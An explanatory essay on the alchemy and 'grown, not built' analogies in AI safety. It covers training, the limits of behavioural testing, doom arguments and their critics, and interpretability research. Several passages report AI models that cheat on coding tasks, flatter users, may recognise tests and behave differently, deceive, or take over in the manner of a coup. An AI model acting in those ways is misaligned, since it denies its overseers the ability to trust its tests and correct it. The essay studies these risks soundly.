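# The alchemy analogy in AI safety arguments about understanding and trust

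## What does it mean to call deep learning alchemy, or to say that AI is grown?

Deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other current AI system. Developers set up a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs score better on examples or tasks. The developers do not write out rules for the system to follow. Writers on AI safety often describe this by saying that deep learning is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, or that AI models are "grown, not built".

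People who call deep learning alchemy mean that its practitioners get real results by trial and error, without a theory that explains why their methods work or predicts when they will fail. Some writers extend the comparison to alignment research, the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People who say that AI is grown mean that no engineer designed the inner parts of a finished model, so none can explain them the way a car designer can explain a gearbox. Safety writers use either claim to support a warning, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) state in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios: the people making AI "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it."

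Alchemy was a practical art with very large ambitions, the best known of which was to turn base metals into gold. Alchemists never managed that, but they did improve distillation and learn to make strong acids, and in 1669 Hennig Brand of Hamburg discovered phosphorus while looking for the philosopher's stone in boiled-down urine. They lacked a correct theory of matter, so they could not tell which of their projects were possible. Getting mercury out of a reddish ore and getting gold out of lead must have looked like similar problems to them. A furnace can extract the mercury, but it can never turn lead into gold, because that requires changing the atomic nucleus.

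In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) used this history to criticize the AI research of the time. He was criticizing hand-written programs for chess and theorem-proving, such as those of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, not networks that learn.

### Rahimi's talk

The present use of "alchemy" dates to December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine learning conference, for a decade-old paper written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, posted on Recht's website as "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks", Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, takes this to mean that the field has more and more tricks that work well but that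 its practitioners understand very poorly. The post's author, who teaches cryptography, also uses the alchemy comparison in class to describe the ciphers people used before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave the subject a mathematical foundation.

Much of the complaint concerned gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Rahimi showed cases in which it behaved erratically, and a week later he and Recht revisited them in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They had to downgrade one case to an ordinary software bug, because a colleague found that a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. They stood by two stranger cases. In one, changing only the order in which the computer added up its numbers could lead training to a dramatically different result. In the other, gradient descent failed to settle on a good answer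 even for a tiny two-layer network. A colleague suspected that the problem's numbers were unreasonably extreme, so Rahimi and Recht made them far milder and got similar behaviour.

Their deeper worry was about how the parts of the craft fit together. Practitioners, they wrote, tune the design of a network until the usual training procedures can fit it. A better procedure, one that lowers the error on the training examples faster, can then leave the network worse at handling new examples. In most engineering one can swap a part for a better part. Here the recipe may work only as a whole, and nobody can say which ingredients matter. Rahimi and Recht said much the same of batch normalisation, a trick that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers: they did not understand it, and it worked amazingly well. (Rahimi had meant to include the compliment in the speech and left it out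 from stage panic.)

Rahimi considered alchemy acceptable for some uses, such as a photo-sharing service. But "we are building systems that govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue," Rahimi said, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), and those systems ought to rest on rigorous, verifiable knowledge. On this view, whether ignorance is acceptable depends on what the system is for. Later safety arguments use the same reasoning, but with higher stakes.

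LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they had used the word to mean a method that produces practical results, not as a pejorative. They used "rigor" to mean better experiments, not more mathematics. They wanted researchers to isolate one cause at a time, as a physicist does, instead of "trying things until they work". They also said explicitly that they did not want the field to slow its pace of invention, though some of the safety writers who have since adopted the word do want it to slow down.

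### Training, with one weight

The saying that AI is grown depends on what training does, which a model with a single weight can show. The model multiplies its input x by a weight w. The input is 2, the correct answer is 10, and w happens to start at 3, so the model outputs 6. It is off by 4, and the squared error, a common measure of error, is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and its sign shows which way to move w. Here the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. The training procedure multiplies the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from w, so w goes from 3 to 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The output is now 9.2, and the squared error has dropped to 0.64. A second step takes w to 4.92 and the error to about 0.03, and further steps bring w closer to 5.

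A person chose the form of the model, the example, the scoring method and the step size, but the weight of 4.6 was calculated from those choices, not chosen directly. The choice of step size matters. With 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step would overshoot to 7.8 and the error would nearly double, to 31.36. For this toy model, algebra shows that the weight approaches 5 if the step size is below 0.25 and swings further away each time if it is above 0.25. Engineers who train large networks have no formula as complete as this. They rely a good deal on experience and smaller trial runs, a practice that invites the word alchemy.

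A language model goes through the same loop on an enormous scale. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with billions or even trillions of random weights because they don't know how to choose good values in advance. The model tries to predict the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

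Researchers can read every weight in the resulting network, and for any prompt they can record what each component did. Neuroscientists would welcome data this complete about a brain. In the toy model, reading the weight is enough to understand it, since a w of 4.92 means that the model multiplies by almost five. In a large model, the weights form a list of billions of numbers, and no one can work out from that list how the model will respond to a new prompt. Opacity usually refers to this condition, in which the makers of a system can read every number in it but cannot say why it produces a given output.

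### Where "grown" comes from

The saying that AI is grown comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the first people to study systematically what goes on inside trained networks. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described the puzzle behind it. People do not know how to write a program that classifies images, yet they can train a network that does, and the puzzle is how the network does it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brought the saying to a much larger audience in 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that Olah is fond of saying generative AI systems are "grown more than they are ...", and he compares them to a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener picks the species, water, sunlight and trellis, and an AI developer picks the network's basic architecture, the broad type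 of data and the training algorithm, but neither picks the shape that emerges.

Later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, titled the second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* *Grown, Not Crafted*. In their online notes to the chapter, they grant that an AI is code running on a computer, but say it breaks many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. The book later also uses the alchemy comparison, as another of the notes, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, mentions. They still think that people could probably understand intelligence in principle, although nobody does yet.

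By 2026, "grown" had become a plain way to explain AI to newspaper readers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the columnists VandeHei and Allen that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than programmers of ordinary software do: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." The columnists concluded that companies have to test a model much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching.

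In *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ruby (2026) recast the idea that AI is grown for people who think of AI as a kind of app. Ruby counts as technology anything that humans have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. Some technologies, such as cars, are built so that every part is there for a reason, and an engineer with enough time could explain them all. Ruby groups AI with wheat and horses, which are not built this way.

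Breeding is arguably a better comparison than growing a tomato plant, because developers decide what to reward, look at the results, and train again. Breeders also often get traits they didn't select for along with the ones they did. But the comparison is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that such a lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology," since farmers improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. If something about AI is unprecedented, it must be more than people depending on a thing whose workings they cannot explain.

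People who build the systems talk this way too. Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when he gave a talk in Palo Alto in May 2023. According to a transcript that VentureBeat obtained, he likened training to "alchemy or transmutation", or to a refinery with data as the crude material. The host asked whether ChatGPT had ever surprised him, given that he had built it. Sutskever said that of course it had, because OpenAI had not built it: "what we build is a process which builds the thing." These stage remarks are better evidence of how insiders see their work than of how much they know. Sutskever also sounds more delighted than worried, which sets his tone well apart from Rahimi's.

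Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, told VentureBeat that engineers can dam a stream or a great river because the same theory of how water moves covers both. Gilbert's concern is that large language models have no comparable theory, so success at one size doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### Two different gaps

Sutskever's answer contains both sayings, the one about an alchemical process and the one about the mysterious thing it produces. Most people who use one will readily use the other, but the two describe different kinds of ignorance.

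Gilbert and Rahimi are describing the lack of a theory of deep learning, that is, general laws that would use a network's design, data and training to predict what it will learn. Olah and Amodei are mainly describing the lack of an explanation of how a particular model's weights produce its answers. Research that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. The two problems are easy to confuse. Synced, reporting on Rahimi's speech, explained the complaint as the "black box problem", meaning that researchers often cannot say why a model gives a particular response. But nearly all the technical examples in *An Addendum to Alchemy* are about why training succeeds or fails, and Rahimi and Recht don't mention interpretability until the very end, where they list it among other, complementary lines of work.

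In the one-weight model it is easy to have either kind of knowledge alone. Someone who knows the example and the step size can predict that w will end up near 5 without seeing the finished model, and someone given only the finished model can see that it multiplies by five without knowing how it was made. Biology has examples of both. Gregor Mendel could predict the proportions of yellow and green peas in a new generation while knowing next to nothing about how a pea plant makes its colours. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood in a circuit, more than two centuries before Darwin offered an explanation of how animals came to have hearts. Amodei makes half of this point in a footnote listing things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as snowflakes and economies.

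Either gap in deep learning could likewise close while the other stays open. With a good theory, a company might know before training any networks that one in a hundred made to a certain recipe will learn to deceive its users. It still wouldn't know from the theory whether the network it has just trained is one of them. Or researchers might come to understand that network completely, find no deception in it, and still be unable to predict what the next training run will produce.

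## Does it follow that a system nobody understands cannot be trusted?

People trust plenty of things that they can't explain, so ignorance alone doesn't settle whether an AI system is trustworthy. Safety writers who go from "nobody understands this" to "nobody should give it much power" rely on several steps in between, and they seldom write all of them out. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

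1. The makers of an AI model do not know why it acts as it does.
2. They therefore have to rely on behavioural testing, which means judging the model by what it does on inputs they choose.
3. Their tests cover only some of the conditions that the model will meet in use.
4. A capable model may act differently outside those conditions.
5. Nobody could undo some of the failures that might follow.
6. So nobody should give the model great power.

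The argument's conclusion is about giving such systems power, so someone who accepts every step can still let a chatbot plan a holiday. Rahimi similarly said that alchemy was acceptable in a photo-sharing service but not in healthcare.

Few AI researchers dispute that developers don't know why a model acts as it does. But in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recount the reaction in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online note to their book. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted when pressed that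 it wasn't true.

Developers may not have to rely on testing alone, because they also know what they trained the model on. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a forum post about public misconceptions, points out that every language model that is good at chess had a lot of chess in its training data, and that further training changes a model's behaviour in fairly predictable ways. Developers can use rules of thumb like these without being able to explain the model's weights. But these rules are better for predicting what a model will be good at than what it will do when it has a chance to misbehave, so developers still depend heavily on tests to predict the latter.

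The alchemy analogy fits this part of the argument well. Alchemists judged substances by what happened in the furnace, and their success in getting mercury out of ore didn't show that they could get gold out of lead. The analogy supports the claims about capable models and permanent failures much less, so those claims need other evidence. Lead doesn't behave differently when an alchemist is watching. A failed experiment might lose an alchemist money or health, but other alchemists could learn from the accident and carry on.

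### What a clean test record can show

Tests can mislead even when the system is far simpler than a chatbot. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so to some extent it was detecting patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

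Even tests that match real use can miss rare failures. If a model's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A tester who sees 3,000 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. (This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.) If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests, and lowering it to one a year would take more than a billion.

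The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 questions, each in a hundred wordings, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Reusing tests causes another problem, as researchers at Anthropic concede on the company's Alignment Science Blog. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, they start to select for models that pass those tests, whether or not the models are safe.

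The bound also holds only if use resembles the tests. If one use in a hundred involves a situation that none of the tests included, a model used a million times a day could fail in all 10,000 of those uses even though it passed every test.

A capable model might also recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Recent models sometimes write during a test that they suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects this may behave just as well outside tests, so its suspicion is not evidence of hidden bad behaviour, but testers can't assume that they are seeing what users will see. Running more tests wouldn't help if the model recognised those too.

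### One shot at the real test

Yudkowsky and Soares push the argument furthest in *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the eleventh chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter is about how AI companies plan to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Collier's (2025) review *More Was Possible*, in the magazine Asterisk, quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimists about alignment to alchemists. They write that engineers who respect a problem don't talk the way these optimists do: "These are what the alchemists of old sounded like", proclaiming grand principles for turning lead into gold.

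The online note *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* discusses Elon Musk's wish for a "truth-seeking" AI. His chatbot, Grok, was by his own admission "too eager to please and be manipulated", and it sometimes answered as if it were Musk. Its makers eventually had to tell it not to look up what Musk had said on controversial topics. Truth-seeking may have been a good principle, but nobody knew how to train a model to follow it.

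Collier thinks the comparison is unfair to alchemists, because real alchemical texts are "painfully specific" and Isaac Newton's work on alchemy doesn't differ much in tone from his physics. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a forum reply, answers that Yudkowsky and Soares weren't criticizing the alchemists' tone. The historical point suggests that alchemists weren't just empty talkers, but keeping careful lab notes didn't enable them to make gold.

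Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it could succeed at both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, describes the comparisons they use to show how hard this is. A space probe often reveals its defects only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an intelligent attacker, which in this case could be the AI itself.

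They argue that learning to read some of an AI's thoughts is not a plan for aligning it, just as learning what goes on inside atoms is not a plan for building a reactor that doesn't melt down. They also don't accept that AI could do the alignment work for us, because they think an AI clever enough to do it would already be too dangerous to trust.

Soares (2023) argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that the obvious remedy, a proper science of AI, might not come in time. Soares expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it would help researchers both aim the system and make it more powerful, and Soares guesses that the gains in power would come first. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that knowing enough to be sure a network will behave well in new situations is not the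 same as knowing enough to rewrite it as an efficient machine, so the two kinds of progress needn't arrive together.

Soares also thinks that without a mature science, the regulators who decide which companies may proceed would have no good way to tell a real solution from a fake one. One company will say that its AI hardly ever uses bad words, another that its AI can't deceive people yet, and another that its AIs will inform on one another. If several teams could predict a model's odd failures in advance, or write by hand small programs that do things only trained networks can do now, regulators could ask scientists which theories deserved some trust, much as they do in other fields.

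But even a good theory would have to work the first time it mattered. Soares imagines a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator, and first makes him mock-dictator of a town to see how he behaves. The trial doesn't reveal much, because the townspeople can still throw Bob out, and commanding an army is a different kind of temptation. A theory of how Bob thinks might predict what he would do with an army, but nobody would have tested the theory in that situation. Soares adds that Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions for a wide range of problems, but would still give the wrong results for a payload sent at close to the speed of light.

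The Newton example poses a problem for the alchemy analogy. Newtonian mechanics is very far from alchemy, so if it can fail under new conditions, turning AI from alchemy into chemistry wouldn't remove the danger Soares describes. Soares seems to accept this, since the post recommends that humanity stop building more capable AI and look for another route to a good future, with "make AI a science again" only as a backup.

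### Drugs, crops and soldiers

The most familiar objection is that people already rely on things nobody fully understands. Commenters on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* list crops, most medicines, the weather, the immune system and other people's brains. One of them distinguishes, much as Ruby does, between what engineers can and can't explain, but finds it a little misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how AI works when nobody talks that way about drugs.

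Others replied that farmers have bred plants for thousands of years, and that this track record has ruled out many dangers. In the calculation above, it counts as an enormous number of tests under the conditions of actual use. People can also survive the failures. A drug endangers only those who take it, and a new variety of wheat can't stop farmers from ploughing it under. Another commenter, addressing the comparison with human brains, notes that most people's preferences are not too crazy and that nobody's abilities are superhuman. Most countries also use courts, audits and elections to limit what any one person can do, and these limits don't require a theory of the brain.

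These replies are much more convincing when applied to a future superintelligence than to the chatbots people use now. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, as Collier notes, and that use is a track record of a kind. It supports trusting similar systems with similar tasks, but it is little evidence about how a more capable system would run a power grid.

Bayesian Investor's *IABIED* (2025), a blog review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares aligning an AI to building an army that won't stage a coup, rather than to alchemy. Alchemists consistently failed to make gold, and the reviewer doesn't see that kind of failure in AI safety. Commanders can run many tests that give moderately good evidence that soldiers will obey, and there is "no big mystery about why soldiers might sometimes disobey." The hard part is checking that their training will hold in circumstances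 unlike any they have met. The reviewer is about 75% confident that researchers already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and thinks the main thing missing is evidence about which ideas are right.

In the comments, a reader objected that comparing AI safety to the problem of controlling an army assumes that what works for soldiers can work for AI. The reader argued that countries can count on their armies, to the extent they can, because they have largely solved the problem of getting soldiers to do what is wanted, including refusing illegal orders. The reviewer replied that the point was only that solutions would look different from the ones Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

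The objection seems right as far as it goes, but the army comparison is still useful. It removes the suggestion that alignment might be impossible, as making gold in a furnace is. The step about untested conditions still holds, since armies sometimes stage coups, often after years of obedience. Soldiers also share human motives with their commanders, and a coup needs many of them to cooperate. An AI company can't assume that either protection applies to copies of a single model.

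### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and say critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they are hardly neutral, but their complaint is specific. In the chapter that argues AIs will have alien motives, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and found almost no research on real models. The online notes do list real cases, such as models that cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, but Barnett and colleagues think cheating and flattery are thoroughly human.

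Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they say, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason to suspect it.

The cookie example shows that opacity by itself doesn't justify suspicion, since nobody can see inside the colleague's head either. It is less convincing when applied to AI, because the colleague didn't go through millions of rounds of training that rewarded every appearance of generosity, and the office has long experience of other people who bring cookies. Developers have much less evidence about what a new model would do with new powers.

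Some readers defended the book. One commenter on a copy of the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum called it "silly" to cite a lack of empirical evidence against an argument about what logically follows from future capabilities. S.K., a LessWrong user who inserted replies throughout a full copy of the essay, called the love of metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments look worse than they are. S.K. also responded to the observation that people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. S.K. argued that a model would gain nothing by trying, because no existing model could survive on its own or take over, and that the leading models probably know when someone is testing them.

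S.K.'s explanation is reasonable, but if weak models behave well because they are weak, their good behaviour can't count against the theory, and only observations of a model strong enough to be dangerous could refute it. That is very close to what Barnett and colleagues mean by unfalsifiable. Defenders could do better by predicting something researchers can look for now, for instance that models will behave worse as they assign a lower probability to being tested.

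### Must there be a sharp break?

Several critics doubt that there will be a single moment when everything has to work. Collier argues that if AI progresses continuously, even quite fast, people will get more than one chance. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people could notice and correct problems.

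Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if people enslaved a brood of young dragons, it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once fully grown, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons are imaginary, so nobody knows how their growth rate affects how safe they are. The Bob example makes the point better. Even if Bob gains power one small office at a time, there will be a first day on which he could get away with a coup, and the earlier days may not have been a test of what he would do then.

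A gradual rise would still help, because an AI that misjudged its chances might act too early and fail, and developers could learn from a failed attempt in a way they couldn't from a successful one. A comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* seems roughly right about where the disagreement lies. It says that without some radical discontinuity, the case for doom may be plausible, but it is hard to see how it could be certain.

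Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a newsletter review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that developers can't make a grown system reliably follow human values, but uses similar reasoning against the rest of the book. If living things and societies are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligence couldn't predict them either and would have to run slow, error-prone experiments like everybody else. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which could ask other AIs how to stop it. On this view, an untrustworthy AI is much less dangerous because people keep most of the power. This is an argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction, but it gives little reason to hand such an AI more power.

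## What kind of understanding would answer the charge, and how much of it exists?

Researchers are working on both gaps. Mechanistic interpretability would explain an existing model, while a theory of deep learning would predict what a training run will produce. Neither is close to complete, but both have progressed considerably since 2025.

### An MRI for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei traces many of AI's risks to opacity. He compares asking a model whether it is deceitful to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also can't list all the "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, so they discover each one by trial. Opacity also makes the danger hard to judge. Because nobody can catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, the arguments are mostly theoretical, and Amodei sympathises both with people who find them compelling and with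 people who don't.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a model's tendency to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor checks on a treatment. Repeated use would weaken the scan, as it does any test. He bet strongly that interpretability would get this far within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

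Researchers scanning networks began with neurons, the small units that each combine many inputs into one number, called an activation. In image models, they found neurons for wheels and for cars, and saw that the car neuron responded to wheels at the bottom of the car. But in language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

Amodei's explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if cats have the pattern (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. The test for a concept multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results. An input only about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for the others. If the input is about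 cats and cars, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), so cats and cars each score about 0.5 and bridges score −1. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. But someone watching only the second neuron would see it rise for cars, fall for bridges and stay at 0 for cats.

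A sparse autoencoder is another network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the neurons' activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then has to rebuild the original activations from the list. In the example, the list would ideally have one entry each for cats, cars and bridges. Researchers call these entries features, and they work out what a feature means from the text that switches it on. Anthropic's researchers have found one for hedging and one for genres of music that express discontent. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

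Researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of the total. They have also traced some circuits, in which features trigger one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which then helps activate "Austin".

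### The Deep Blue standard

In an online note to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe one of the most impressive demonstrations they had seen by the end of 2024. Language models at the time often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model made this mistake, the researchers looked at which positions were most active, especially at the word "bigger", and found some that they had linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

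The last step matters most because it tested the explanation. If the dates and verses had only been active at the same time as the mistake, suppressing them shouldn't have corrected it. Yudkowsky applauded but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The researchers also knew about the mistake beforehand, while Amodei's scan would have to find problems that nobody had noticed.

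Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant, and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. With a range that wide, they are mainly saying that the field has very far to go.

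The Deep Blue standard may be stricter than trust requires. Deep Blue's builders couldn't work out its moves in their heads, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew that every part of it was there to play chess, so it wouldn't do anything else. Interpretability researchers could make AI much safer without coming close to explaining every number in a model if they could establish similar limits, such as that nothing in the model tracks whether someone is watching. But showing that something is absent requires a nearly complete search, so 3% of the features isn't enough.

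### Are the neurons already clean?

The main challenge to the claim that models are deeply opaque is Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped produce the early evidence that neurons were hopelessly mixed, and now thinks the field, himself included, misread it. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model called Inception v1, responded to both cats and cars. He now says it was detecting a V shape that both share.

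In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, researchers judged about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs only because their jobs expanded during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

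The two percentages come from different models and different tools, so they don't measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how far one looks into a neuron's weaker activations. He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. He also works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, which stands to gain if customers believe that models are readable.

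*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, relays reactions that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because one can know the main job of most of the parts in a machine and still understand very little of what the machine does.

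Goodfire published fuller evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested short descriptions of what neurons do in another Qwen model. Given a description, an AI judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, a fairly easy test. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do have mixed functions.

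Some of the remaining mixture may be harmless. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires for two largely unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

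Clean neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), where the need to save space is greater.

### From readable parts to a predictable model

Even if every neuron had a clear function, a model could be hard to predict because so many of them act together. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's loss limit of 2.9% to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed only 21.5%. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. If researchers had descriptions of all 286,000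 that were right 99.9% of the time, about 286 would still be wrong at every token. Many of those errors might cancel out or not matter, but nobody can tell which from the descriptions alone.

Averages can also hide the failures that worry safety researchers. Suppose a model's loss averages 2 per token, in the usual logarithmic units. A rise of 2.9% then adds an average of 0.058 per token. But if the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss there would go up by 5.8, and the probability the model gives the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. Goodfire's researchers find that the strongest activations are both the most important and the easiest to describe. That helps with ordinary text, but a rare and dangerous behaviour might depend on activations that are usually weak.

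Chris Olah wrote in a research update from Anthropic's interpretability team that even if researchers manage to break a very large model into understandable pieces, they still have to turn those pieces into an understanding of the whole.

Partial understanding of models already helps auditors detect some problems, but it falls well short of detecting most of them reliably. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), published weeks before Amodei's target year, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. But neurons usually detected harmful text less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

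Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic interpretability will ever provide this understanding. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he argues that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave nearly everything out. It will tend to omit the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

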